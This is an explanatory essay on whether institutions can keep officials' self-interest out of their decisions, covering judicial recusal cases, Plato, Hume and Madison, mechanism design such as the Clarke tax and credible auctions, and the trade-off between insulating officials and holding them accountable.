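# Can institutions keep self-interest out of the decisions of those who hold power?

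## What it means for an official to be swayed by self-interest

A conflict of interest arises when someone who decides on behalf of others stands to gain or lose from the decision. Fixed salaries for judges, registers of ministers' shareholdings, elections, outside auditors and rights of appeal all exist at least partly to deal with such conflicts. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and political theorists disagree about how far these arrangements can keep private gains and losses from influencing public decisions.

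An *official* is anyone who holds power on behalf of others, such as a judge, a minister, a regulator, an auditor or a company director. The *principal* is the person or public for whom the official is supposed to act. A mayor's principal is the town's residents. *Moral hazard* is the problem that a principal cannot fully observe what an official does, so the official may act for private gain. For example, a food inspector who visits a kitchen alone can take a bribe and file a clean report. *Adverse selection* is the problem that an official's aims or abilities are hidden when the official is chosen. A candidate for chief of police who wants the job for the bribes will give much the same interview as one who wants to stop bribery.

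The last term, *Nash equilibrium*, comes from game theory and means a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs. An inspector there who stopped taking bribes would lose that income, the supervisor would lose a cut and might resent it, and everyone else would continue as before. If nobody gains by reforming alone, the corruption is an equilibrium, even if every member would rather work in an agency without bribery.

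### Four private stakes

An official can gain or lose money, office, status and self-regard. Money includes bribes, shares, fees and a well-paid job after leaving office. Office covers re-election, reappointment and promotion. Status is the regard of other people, including colleagues, newspapers, old friends and, for some officials, posterity. Self-regard is the official's wish to go on believing that he or she is fair and competent and was right last time. Because of it, a minister may not want to read the evaluation of a favourite scheme that is failing, even with no money in the scheme, a safe seat and a friendly press.

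The four kinds of self-interest differ in how easily an outsider can see and remove them. A judge can list shares on a form and sell them in an afternoon, but can't sell a reputation. Self-regard remains even when an official decides in isolation.

A gain counts as a stake only if it depends on the decision. A judge's salary, for example, is not a stake in a case if it is the same whichever side wins. According to The Nation (2026), US judicial guidelines let judges receive payments even from a defendant in a pending case, provided that the ruling will not change the amount. This condition removes the direct financial stake, but the judge may still want to stay on good terms with the payer.

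### Stake, sway and error

People often confuse three states that can occur separately. An official *has a stake* when one available option would leave the official better off than another. An official is *swayed* when, without the stake and with everything else the same, the official would have decided differently. An official *errs* when the decision is wrong by the standard the principal cares about, whether that is the law, the facts or the public good. Sway is much the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, while a stake can be found in the official's circumstances and an error in the decision itself.

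A judge can rule correctly in a case where he has a financial interest, and we may still not know whether that interest swayed him. William Dimes, lord of the manor of Rickmansworth, had a dispute with a canal company over strips of land beneath its canal. The company won an order against him, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld it on appeal. The House of Lords report, *William Dimes*, records that Cottenham held shares in the company worth several thousand pounds and that Dimes did not know this. In June 1852, in *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, the Lords set Cottenham's decree aside. Lord Campbell said that no one could suppose Cottenham "in the remotest degree, influenced" by his interest, but that the decree had to be set aside because no man may be a judge in his own cause. Three days later the Lords heard Dimes's appeal on its merits and confirmed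 the original order. Cottenham therefore had a stake in the case but, on the Lords' view of the law, made no error. Strictly, we don't know whether the stake influenced him. Campbell was speaking about a colleague, and a correct ruling can't settle the question because the law and Cottenham's shares both gave him reason to rule for the company.

Self-interest can also sway an official toward the right decision. Suppose a minister abolishes a popular but ruinous subsidy because she wants historians to remember her well, and she would otherwise have left it alone. The public has no complaint about this decision, but it might object to her next one if historians prefer a grand new bridge to the maintenance of old ones.

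Hurwicz describes a real case that looks similar, in which senior judicial officials used a sting operation to break up a bribery chain. The sting advanced their careers and shielded them from blame, and Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe that they acted out of self-interest. They may have, but honest officials would have run the same sting and won the same promotions, so the benefit alone does not show what motivated them.

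The remaining case is the honest official who makes a mistake. A planning officer misreads a flood map and approves forty houses on a flood plain, with nothing to gain either way. Better maps or a second reader would do more to prevent this than a bonus for honesty, which would not help. Real cases are rarely so clear. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons of the US Court of Appeals wrote an opinion favouring Ford in a trademark dispute after her husband's financial adviser had bought Ford shares for his retirement account. She had wrongly believed that her husband's holdings did not oblige her to step aside, and called the misunderstanding "an honest one", according to the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*. Nothing in the article suggests that the shares influenced her, but an official who had been swayed would offer the same explanation and might believe it.

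That last possibility appears in Plato's *Republic*, in a passage on testing future rulers. Socrates says that people lose true beliefs in several ways. Argument or time may take a belief away without their noticing, which he likens to theft. Pain may force it out, and pleasure or fear may change it, as if by a spell. Theft in this sense is ordinary error, while the spell is a kind of sway that changes the belief itself. Officials swayed in this way sincerely think they are following the evidence, so asking them about their motives will not settle much.

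### Why the law looks for stakes, and what it takes to find sway

Legal rules mostly do not require proof that self-interest swayed an official, because that is so hard to establish. The US statute on the disqualification of judges defines a financial interest as ownership of any legal or equitable interest, "however small" (govinfo). Owning one share in a party to the case is therefore enough to disqualify a judge, whether or not it tempted them.

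Because the test is so simple, it misses some cases. Judge Carl Barbier handled many of the lawsuits over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, although he had owned bonds in two of the companies involved, Halliburton and Transocean. He sold the bonds early in the litigation, and an appeals court ruled that he could stay on because such bonds are not a financial interest under the recusal statute. The law professor Benjamin Johnson objects, in the ABA Journal's *To recuse or not?*, that a bondholder also benefits when the company does well.

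A financial stake in a case also doesn't prove that it swayed the judge. The Wall Street Journal found that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases between 2010 and 2018 involving companies in which they or their families owned stock. About two-thirds of their rulings on contested motions favoured the side in which they had an interest, according to a passage from the Journal quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. But large companies may well win that often before judges who own no stock in them. To explain why the judges had heard these cases, the courts' administrators cited inadvertent mistakes, software flaws and "simple human error", and pointed out that the cases were a tiny fraction of 2.5 million, but this reply doesn't address how the judges ruled.

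A proper test needs a comparison group, which US federal courts provide by assigning cases to judges at random. In *Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations*, Knill, Kindelsperger and Ovtchinnikov (2021) found that judges who owned shares in other firms in a litigant's industry, which the one-share rule does not cover, were more likely to rule for the litigant. When the litigant was the defendant, plaintiffs won less often and received less money. The researchers also examined reversals by appeal courts, and argue that the judges' knowledge of the industry cannot explain the pattern. The study comes about as close to direct evidence of sway as research on real judges gets.

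In *How Does Judges' Personal Exposure to Financial Fraud Affect White-Collar Sentencing?*, Nguyen, Raghunandan and Scherf (2025) found minimal evidence that judges who had owned shares in a fraudulent firm were then harsher on white-collar defendants from other firms. Like the earlier study, theirs used random assignment, and they fixed their method in advance. The two results can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because these judges had a grievance but would not have recovered any money by giving a harsh sentence in somebody else's case.

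The evidence is harder to interpret when the stakes are not financial. *Just Friends?* (Roychowdhury, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges with social ties to a company's executives were significantly more likely to dismiss lawsuits against the company, and that differences in case severity did not explain this. The judges may have wanted to keep their friends' good opinion, or they may simply have trusted people they knew, which would be a bias but not obviously a selfish one.

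### Guardians and knaves

Writers have long disagreed about how much virtue a constitution should assume. In Plato's *Republic*, the guardians, who rule and defend the ideal city, own no private property beyond necessities. They eat together, may not touch gold or silver, and receive a stipend that just covers each year's needs. Socrates warns that if they acquire land and money of their own, they will become the citizens' enemies and masters instead of their helpers. Adeimantus objects that the guardians will not be very happy. Socrates answers that the aim is the happiness of the whole city, but this does not explain why anyone would agree to be a guardian.

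Hurwicz treats Plato as the great optimist about guardians because Glaucon, a speaker in the *Republic*, calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In context, Glaucon is talking about drunkenness. The rest of Plato's scheme is much less trusting. Examiners tempt and frighten the candidates from childhood, anyone may walk into a guardian's house, and Socrates will not affirm that the guardians' education has been good enough.

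Some five centuries later the Roman satirist Juvenal asked who will guard the guardians. In his poem, friends advise a husband to lock up his wife, and he replies that she will begin with the guards. In 1899 E. O. Winstedt, an Oxford undergraduate, reported a manuscript with a longer version of the passage, in which the guards stay silent because they share in the guilt. *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment* (2000) explains that scholars still dispute whether this version is authentic. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz replies that it can end with voters, or with officials who keep to their ethical standards.

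David Hume argued in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave with no end but private interest. He did not believe this of actual people, and admitted it was strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained that honour restrains a person acting alone, but a party member can count on his own side's approval whatever his opponents say. And because assemblies decide by vote, a self-interested majority is enough to make the whole body act as if no member cared about the public. Critics have since objected that rules written for knaves may drive away or corrupt everyone else.

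Hume then applied the maxim to the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have taken over the rest of the constitution. He argued that it didn't because the Crown could give offices to individual members, whose private interest therefore lay in leaving the Crown some power. Opponents called this practice corruption. Hume defended it, though not outright bribery, and conceded that nobody could say exactly how much of it was safe.

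James Madison applied a similar idea to the structure of government in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. He argued that each branch should have as little say as possible over the others' appointments and pay, and that its members should have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist encroachment. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He considered elections the primary control and called these devices "auxiliary precautions". His argument depends on rivals gaining more from resisting each other than from colluding, as Hurwicz's inspectors and supervisors did when they split the bribes instead of checking one another.

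### Four routes for a designer

Between them, these writers used all the routes open to someone designing an institution: remove the official's stake in a decision, choose officials it won't sway, check the decision, or turn the stake to good use. Removing the stake changes the official's circumstances. Choosing the right officials leaves the stake in place but is meant to keep it from swaying the decision. Checks are meant to catch errors, whatever their cause. Designers who turn the stake to good use accept that officials will be swayed and try to make it sway them in the right direction.

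Removal is the most literal approach. Plato's ban on property is an example, and so is a current proposal by Fix the Court, a campaign group, that US Supreme Court justices sell their individual shares or hold only bonds, mutual funds and index funds. Johnson's objection about bonds also applies here. To show that removal works, one would compare the decisions of officials who have the stake with those of officials who by chance do not, and check that the gap closes once the rule takes effect. One would also have to check that another stake had not taken its place, since a judge with no shares and a job for life still has friends, and earlier rulings to defend.

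Economists call a set of rules *incentive compatible* when each participant does best by doing what the designer wants. If an arrangement turns self-interest to good use, raising the reward for good decisions should improve them without worsening the parts of the job that the reward doesn't cover. For Hurwicz's sting, the most useful evidence would be how the same officials handled corruption whose exposure would have embarrassed them.

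Selection is harder to test, because a dishonest candidate has every reason to appear honest when examined. A useful comparison keeps the rules and pay fixed, varies only how officials are chosen, and observes what they do when they think nobody is watching. Plato's trials began in childhood and continued for years, which would make honesty harder to fake.

The clearest evidence on checks comes from imposing them at random, for instance by warning half of a set of offices that auditors are coming and comparing the results with the other half. A check does not require anyone to establish an official's motives. The Lords, for example, could confirm the order against Dimes without deciding what had motivated Cottenham. But a check needs someone who can recognise a wrong decision and is willing to report it, and that person is also an official, with the same four kinds of stake.

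## Rules that make honesty pay, and who runs them

Of the four routes, economists have worked most on turning self-interest to good use, in the field of mechanism design. A *mechanism* is a set of rules for what each participant may do and what outcome follows from their choices. In an election, for example, each voter may mark one name, and the candidate with the most marks takes office. Hurwicz, whose work opened up the field, distinguishes the mechanism from the *game* people play under it, which also includes how much each person likes each outcome. A parliament can change how votes turn into seats, but not which candidate a voter prefers.

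A mechanism is incentive compatible if doing what its designer wants is in each participant's interest. In a *strategy-proof* mechanism, the stronger kind, honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others do. In the weaker kind, honesty is each participant's best choice as long as the others are honest too, so honesty by everyone is a Nash equilibrium.

Rules that look fair can fail even the weaker requirement. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, imagines a mediator who helps a seller and a buyer agree on a price. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with even odds, and each knows only their own figure. The mediator asks both for their figures and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between. A seller who admits to $0 sells for $10 or $50 and gains $30 on average. If he claims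 $80 instead, he sells only to the $100 buyer, but for $90, and gains $45 on average, so he lies. Myerson then changes the rule. When one side is eager to trade (a $0 seller or a $100 buyer) and the other is not, the deal goes ahead only five times in six, at a price that gives the reluctant side no profit. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, but one time in twelve overall, a worthwhile deal falls through.

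Myerson also explains the *revelation principle*, which allows economists to concentrate on mechanisms that reward honesty. For any equilibrium of any institution in which people lie or disobey, a trustworthy mediator could produce the same result by asking everyone for the truth, working out how each person would have lied or disobeyed, and acting on that. Suppose two bidders must pay what they bid, and each therefore bids half of what the object is worth to them. The mediator can ask for their true values and halve them. Neither bidder gains by lying, because the mediator already turns their true value into the bid they would choose themselves.

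The principle assumes that the mediator does what he promised, and Myerson's repaired plan also requires him to keep the reports secret. If the seller who values the object at $0 learned that the buyer had reported $100, he could claim to value it at $80 and expect $66.67 instead of $50.

### A tax that rewards honest answers

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that makes honesty pay when a group decides on something all its members will share. Suppose three citizens, Ana, Ben and Cora, must decide whether to build a footbridge. After paying their shares of the building cost, Ana would be £20 better off, Ben £15 better off, and Cora, whose garden the bridge would overlook, £30 worse off. Each privately reports a gain or loss to a collector, and they build the bridge if the total is more than zero. If all three report honestly, the total is £5, so the bridge goes ahead.

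Each citizen then pays for the effect of their report on the other two. Without Ana's report the figures would be +15 and −30, and there would be no bridge. Her report costs Ben and Cora £15 between them, so she pays £15. Without Ben's report the figures would be +20 and −30, so he pays £10. Cora pays nothing, because the bridge goes ahead with or without her report. In general, if the other people's figures add up to S, someone whose report reverses the decision pays the size of S, and anyone else pays nothing.

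Ana can't gain by lying, because her tax depends only on what Ben and Cora report. Her own report affects only whether the bridge is built, and she is £5 better off after tax if it is. Exaggerating would leave her tax unchanged, and reporting £15 or less would stop the bridge. Reporting £16 would have the same result as telling the truth here, but if Cora's loss had been £33, it would have stopped a bridge that was still worth having for Ana. Ben is in the same position. Cora could stop the bridge only by claiming a loss of at least £35, and she would then owe £35 in tax to avoid a loss of £30.

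This protection works only against people who lie on their own. If Ana and Ben agree to report £40 each, neither report alone reverses the decision, so neither of them pays anything. The scheme also doesn't compensate Cora for her £30 loss. It picks the option with the largest total gain, which may not be fair.

### Who keeps the £25?

Ana and Ben have paid £25, none of which goes towards the bridge, since their figures already allow for its cost. The bridge is worth only £5 to the three of them together, so if the £25 goes to someone else, the three end up £20 worse off than with no bridge.

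Suppose the collector keeps the money and records Cora's loss as £34 instead of £30. The total is still above zero, so the bridge goes ahead, but the taxes rise.

| | Cora's loss recorded as £30 | Cora's loss recorded as £34 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's tax | £15 | £19 |
| Ben's tax | £10 | £14 |
| Cora's tax | £0 | £0 |
| Collector receives | £25 | £33 |

None of the three can tell that anything is wrong. Ana knows only her own report and her own bill, and £19 is what she would owe if Cora really stood to lose £34. Cora pays no tax, and she would have paid none under an honest collector either.

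A dishonest collector can make money even when everybody agrees. If Cora would actually gain £10 from the bridge, nobody's report would reverse the decision, and an honest collector would receive nothing. A dishonest one could record her as losing £34 and collect £33.

So far the lie only moves money from Ana and Ben to the collector. But if they come to expect it, and so think they will pay nearly whatever they report, they will report less, perhaps £16 and £12. The figures then add up to less than zero, and the three give up a bridge worth £5 to them.

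Miller and Hammond (1994), in *Why Politics is More Fundamental Than Economics*, argue that this problem is general. They reject the hope that incentives could provide public goods, such as bridges and clean air, in a neutral, non-political way. They accept that efficient schemes exist, both for hidden information and for hidden actions, but argue that such schemes inevitably leave a surplus, which its owner can increase by distorting the scheme. The owner therefore has a stake in inefficiency and cannot credibly promise not to distort the scheme. They conclude that efficiency depends on solving the political problem of how central officials can credibly commit to a scheme that is against their own interest.

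The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each can fail. There might be no surplus, or the owner might be unable or unwilling to distort the scheme.

### Why the surplus is hard to remove

Giving the £25 back in equal shares of £8.33 would not fix this, because a refund that grows with what a person reports gives that person a reason to misreport. Cora could then do what the collector did. By claiming a loss of £34, she would raise the taxes to £33 and her own share to £11.

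In the 1970s Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no scheme can always choose the option with the greatest total value, make honesty everyone's best choice whatever the others do, and always pay out exactly what it takes in. A refund to Ana that depends only on what Ben and Cora report would give her no reason to lie. Refunds of this kind can return some of the money, but not all of it in every case. Destroying the money would remove the collector's temptation, but it would cost £25 to people who gained £5 from the bridge.

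The theorem allows schemes that reward honesty or cooperation in a weaker sense. Hurwicz describes one by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard for three or more participants, each of whom names a number that need not be a true valuation. Its equilibrium is efficient and its taxes balance, but each person's choice is best only given what the others choose. Miller and Hammond's "inevitably" is therefore too strong. But whoever collects the numbers and sends out the bills could overcharge one participant and keep the difference.

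*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses a similar difficulty, which arises when effort is hidden. Suppose ten partners can each do a job that takes £20 worth of effort and adds £50 to the firm's earnings, and nobody can see who has worked. If they split the earnings equally, a partner who works gets only £5 of the £50, so nobody works. Suppose instead that the firm pays each partner £50 if earnings reach the full £500, and nothing if they fall short. A partner who shirks while the others work then saves £20 of effort but loses £50, so each partner does better to work if the others do.

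The threat is believable only if someone outside the partnership takes the £450 that remains when one partner shirks, because the partners themselves would rather share it than lose it. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for an owner, who would run incentive schemes that do not balance the budget. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, replied that the outsider then faces a moral hazard too. In the example, he receives nothing if everyone works and £450 if one partner shirks, so he could secretly pay a partner £100 to shirk and keep £350. They suggest this is one reason active supervision is more common than such schemes, even though it uses up resources. Miller and Whitford (2007), in *The principal's moral hazard*, observe that public agencies in particular rarely use pure incentive contracts and rely instead on monitoring and sanctions.

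Partners who dislike risk may not need the outsider. In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the partners when earnings are low. If the firm picks the survivor at random, a partner who shirks has one chance in ten of receiving the whole £450. Shirking is then worth £45 on average and working is worth £30 after subtracting the effort, but a cautious partner may well prefer the certain £30. Nobody outside the firm profits from a shortfall under this contract, although somebody must still conduct the draw fairly.

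### A seller who invents a bid

Whether the operator can distort a scheme depends on what the participants can check. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies auctions in which the auctioneer may break the rules in any way that no single bidder can detect.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This auction is strategy-proof for the same reason as Clarke's tax, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. Suppose the bids are $100 and $60. The winner should pay $60, but the seller, who has seen both bids, invents a third bid of $95 and charges $95. The winner can't object, because someone else might really have bid $95. Akbarpour and Li call this possibility an innocent explanation. They define an auction as *credible* if the auctioneer can't do better by breaking the rules in ways that have innocent explanations.

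Some auctioneers have cheated winning bidders. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted that he had charged an elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. According to a trade newsletter that Akbarpour and Li quote, some companies that run online ad auctions raised the minimum price after the bids had come in, and the practice persisted because neither buyers nor publishers could see all the data.

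In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so the seller cannot overcharge him by misreporting the other bids. But bidders must guess how far below their true value to bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. This is strategy-proof, because each bidder need only stay in until the price reaches what the object is worth to him. With the right minimum price it is also credible, meaning the seller has no incentive to break the rules in ways bidders cannot detect. But it takes several rounds, and some advertising auctions must finish within milliseconds. Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can be any two of sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three. The theorem assumes that each bidder knows what the object is worth to him, that these values are independent and come from the same distribution,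 and that only the winner pays.

The result also exposes a limit of the revelation principle, the principle that designers lose nothing by considering only mechanisms in which everyone reports their private information at the start. This is true only if the mediator is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy one can use the reports to work out exactly how far to cheat. The collector could safely raise Cora's loss to £34 because he already knew that Ana and Ben would bear anything below £35.

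In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) tested whether people cheat when they can do so unseen, in a laboratory experiment at the University of East Anglia. In each round two buyers bid for an imaginary object worth up to 100 tokens to each of them, and a third person played the seller and kept the revenue. The instructions gave the second-price rule, under which the winner pays the losing bid, but also told everyone that the seller could charge any price up to the winner's bid. Of the 48 sellers, 3 never overcharged and 23 always did. On average the sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids. In theory buyers should foresee this and bid low enough to leave the seller no better off. They did not bid that low, and the average price was 53 tokens, compared with 36 when sellers could not change it.

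Yet only six sellers took the whole gap every time. Dianat and Freer suspected that the others disliked breaking a rule, so they ran the experiment again with the same powers but no mention of the second-price rule. Sellers then took 27 percentage points more of the gap. The rule had therefore restrained sellers somewhat even though nobody enforced it, which counts against the idea that a promise is worthless when the person making it can gain by breaking it. But 43 of the 48 original sellers told the truth in a separate task that paid more for lying, so many people who overcharged were not habitual liars. The instructions openly gave sellers the power to set the price, and some may have thought it fair to use it, which would be harder for a collector who falsifies a record to believe.

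### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz distinguishes two games in examples like these. The *legal game* contains only the moves the rules allow. The *true game* contains all the moves people can make, including illegal ones, and their actual consequences. In the legal game of the footbridge, three citizens choose what to report, and the collector is not a player. In the true game, the collector is a fourth player, who can write 34 where Cora wrote 30. Ana also has more moves, such as refusing to pay her bill.

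Hurwicz disputes the claim, made by some economists, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. He points out that this argument compares a player's equilibrium move only with other legal moves, and assumes that machinery exists to produce the outcome the rules prescribe. Honesty may be an equilibrium among the three citizens when the collector follows the rules, but that doesn't show that he will follow them. Once we include his illegal moves, the honest outcome may no longer be an equilibrium.

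In Hurwicz's account, enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. He thinks it is too strong to demand that this hold for every player whatever the others do, because even a law-abiding person may lose by obeying the law when everyone else breaks it. The inspectors who shared their bribes with their supervisors were in that position. He therefore asks whether the equilibrium outcomes of the true game are the ones legislators intended. The answer depends on people's preferences as well as the rules, and he suggests that Prohibition in the United States failed for this reason.

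The state itself can also operate a mechanism. Myerson's lecture includes a model in which investors hold back their capital unless they have credible political guarantees that the government will not seize it. The difficulty is that such a government has too much legal power. Why rulers would ever agree to give up some of that power is a separate problem.

### Holding the operator to the rules

One reply to Miller and Hammond is to appoint an operator who has no share in the surplus. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the person running such a scheme can gain by cheating and designed a payment that removes the incentive. For the footbridge, the simplest version is a flat fee for the collector, with the £25 going to the town treasury. He could then no longer profit from recording Cora's loss as £34, but he would also lose nothing by recording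 it as £16. That would cut Ana's tax to £1 and Ben's to nothing, and they could share the £24 they saved with him. The treasury would also now gain from high taxes, as the collector did before.

Spreading the surplus among many owners weakens that interest. Falaschetti and Miller (2001) argue in *Constraining Leviathan* that any scheme that removes moral hazard among its participants must create it in the outside agent who runs the scheme, but that a large group is less likely to exploit this than a single person. If ten thousand residents shared the money, a lie that raised it from £25 to £33 would bring each of them less than a tenth of a penny, and few would bother. Free-riding, which usually makes public goods hard to provide, would here make cheating hard to organise. But ten thousand residents can't calculate taxes together, so they need someone to do it for them, and that person has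 a much larger individual stake.

Making the reports public is a more direct remedy. Akbarpour and Li note that the auctioneer cannot cheat if all the bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously. They also prove that the more bidders share with one another afterwards, the fewer ways the auctioneer has to cheat undetected. Ana could discover the false 34 by talking briefly with Cora. Publishing only the final price helps much less, because each losing bidder may think that somebody else made the second-highest bid. Dianat and Freer recommend that sellers disclose the two highest bids.

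People who hear the others' reports too early may change their own, as Myerson's seller would. Cryptography can keep reports secret until everyone has submitted one. Each bidder publishes a scrambled version of the bid, which nobody can read and the bidder cannot later alter, and unscrambles it after the deadline. The seller can no longer add a bid of $95 after seeing one of $100. She could, however, submit many scrambled bids of her own beforehand, at $65, $70, $75 and so on, and then unscramble only those below $100. A large enough deposit on each bid, which she loses if she leaves the bid scrambled, makes this unprofitable. These fake bids are called shill bids, and *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) proves that a revenue-maximising auction with the strongest form of resistance to them is credible.

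Openness can also help people collude. If the collector publishes every report, Ana and Ben can each check that the other kept the promise to report £40. Auction houses usually conceal the winner's identity, and one justification is that secrecy tempts members of a bidding ring to cheat on one another.

Open ascending auctions instead limit what the operator learns. With the earlier bidders, who would pay $100 and $60, an honest seller stops when the second drops out and sells at $60. A dishonest one might pretend that a rival is still bidding, but she doesn't know that the remaining bidder would go as high as $100. If his limit is $70 and she pushes past it, he leaves and she has no sale. Akbarpour and Li prove that this risk deters her. A bidder's best strategy stays the same under any cheating he can't detect, so if some form of cheating raised the seller's expected revenue, she could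 announce it as the rule and earn more, which is impossible because the original auction already earns as much as any auction could. The proof requires the right minimum price, because a seller who starts too low does gain by inventing bids up to that price.

The ascending auction is also more robust than the sealed first-price auction. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) finds that if only the seller knows what the object costs her, the optimal first-price auction stops being credible, while an ascending one can still be. It also shows that the ascending auction withstands secret deals between the seller and one bidder, which can undermine a first-price auction even when the seller makes public announcements. More simply, the seller in a first-price auction can ask the winner for more money. A bidder who values an object at $100 may win with a bid of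 $50, and the seller can then ask for $70. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that the bidder will accept, because his threat to refuse anything above $50 is not believable. For officials, the main limitation is that auctions suit decisions that come down to a price, such as selling mineral rights, and most decisions by judges and planning officers do not.

Repeated dealings could make the operator's promise credible without any new rules. Inventing the $95 bid earns the seller $35 today, so she will refrain if she expects it to lose her more than $35 in future business. But she probably won't be caught when every overcharge has an innocent explanation. Buyers may become suspicious if the second bid is always just below the first, but this takes many sales and somebody to keep a record of them. The elderly man in Connecticut was a regular customer who trusted his auctioneer, and the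 auctioneer's wife, who worked in the business, was the one who noticed the overcharging and objected. Dianat and Freer's experiment doesn't measure how much reputation would have helped, because they regrouped buyers and sellers anonymously in each round to remove its effect. A public collector also has less to fear than an auctioneer, since Ana and Ben can't go to a competitor for their bridge.

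## Insulated officials and accountable officials

Paying the footbridge collector a flat fee would be a form of *insulation*, which means that a particular kind of gain or loss to an official does not depend on the official's decision. *Accountability* means that someone can reward, punish or remove the official for the decision. The collector is accountable to the town council if it can dismiss him because it dislikes his sums.

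For any single stake, more insulation means less accountability. The council can use the threat of dismissal only if the collector's job depends on what he decides, and insulating the job removes that dependence. But an official has several stakes and may answer to several people. The collector could receive a flat fee and still face dismissal for falsifying a record, which would insulate his pay but not his job. A judge may be protected from the government but accountable to voters, or the reverse. We therefore learn little from calling an official "independent" unless we know which gains and losses no longer depend on the official's decisions, and who controls the others.

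### Hiring a stranger

From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities put their courts and much of their government under a *podestà*, a magistrate from another city who usually served for a year or six months. Leading families feuded, and a local magistrate would have belonged to one of them or feared another. The podestà brought his own judges, notaries and guards. City statutes commonly forbade him to trade, marry locally or dine with citizens. Before he could leave, a panel heard complaints against him, and the city could fine him.

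A magistrate with no relatives or business in town can't favour them. The short term also limited the harm a badly chosen podestà could do, though in some cities one stayed on and became the lord. The bans left one personal interest in place, because many of these men made a career of moving from city to city and needed somebody to recommend them for the next post.

Modern protections for officials also remove some personal stakes and leave others. US federal judges hold office during good behaviour, so a president who dislikes a ruling can't dismiss them. But a trial judge may still hope for promotion to an appeal court, and the president and the Senate control those appointments. A long renewable term only postpones an official's stake in reappointment, which grows again as the term runs out, while a single non-renewable term removes it. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court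 serve a single twelve-year term, but some leave young enough to want another job. A fixed salary protects a judge's pay but not any other income the judge has.

*Divestiture* means selling an asset that could create a conflict. It removes the financial stake from every later decision, so nobody has to notice the conflict case by case. *Recusal* means stepping aside from one decision. The official keeps any financial stake, but recusal can also deal with friendships and old quarrels. However, the judge usually decides first whether to step aside, and somebody else must then take the case. Nobody replaces a US Supreme Court justice who steps aside, and if the others split four to four, the lower court's ruling stands. Litigants who dislike a judge might also use recusal rules to force a change, for example by hiring the judge's brother as a lawyer.

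### The politician and the judge

Whether an official should be insulated depends on what the official would do with the freedom. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) uses a small model to compare decisions made by referendum, by an official who must face re-election (a "politician") and by an official who cannot lose office (a "judge", though the label also fits many appointed bureaucrats).

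The model has two periods. In each, somebody must choose between two actions, one of which is right for the public. Voters believe one of them, the popular action, is right with probability p, which is at least one half. An official knows which action is right. With probability π, also at least one half, she shares the public's aims and prefers the right action. Otherwise she prefers the wrong one. Voters can't tell which sort of official they have. The public gains 1 from each right decision and nothing from a wrong one.

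The official gains G when she herself takes the action she prefers, which Maskin and Tirole describe as leaving a legacy. She also gains R, for perks and prestige, in each period she holds office. She multiplies next period's gains by β, which is lower the less she cares about the future. Suppose a politician could win re-election only by taking an action she dislikes. She would give up G now and receive β(G + R) later, because with no further election ahead she could then do as she pleased. The ratio of the two is the *notional discount factor*:

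δ = β(G + R)/G

If δ is above 1, the official cares more about keeping office than about deciding this question her own way. With G = 10, R = 5 and β = 0.8, δ is 1.2. If R falls to 1, δ is 0.88.

Suppose p is 0.55, as it might be on a technical question where voters do little better than a coin toss, and π is 0.7. A referendum picks the popular action twice, so the public expects 2p = 1.10 right decisions. A judge follows her own preference twice, so the public expects 2π = 1.40 right decisions.

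A politician with δ above 1 takes the popular action whatever she knows to be right, which is called *pandering*. Her first decision is right with probability p. Voters re-elect her without having learned anything about her, since both sorts of official behave alike, so her second decision is right with probability π. The expected number of right decisions is p + π = 1.25. This is halfway between the totals for the referendum and the judge, so it can never exceed the higher of the two.

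A politician with δ below 1 does what she prefers, so her first decision is right with probability 0.7. In this version of the model, voters don't find out before the election whether it was right, but her choice gives them some evidence about her aims. If she takes the popular action, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52, the chance that she shares the public's aims rises to 0.74 and voters keep her. If she takes the unpopular action, the chance falls to 0.66 and they replace her with a newcomer, for whom it is 0.7. The second decision is then right with probability 0.721, and the total is 1.421. In general the total is π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)], which is always more than 2π.

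So insulation is better for the public only when officials badly want to keep office. With these numbers, pandering leaves the public 0.15 worse off than a judge would, while the chance to replace officials leaves it only 0.021 better off. Voters also have only a crude clue to an official's aims. When an official who shares the public's aims takes the unpopular action, it is the right one, so about two-thirds of the politicians whom voters remove have just made the right decision. If voters knew more, with p at 0.8, a referendum would give 1.60, more than any official in the example.

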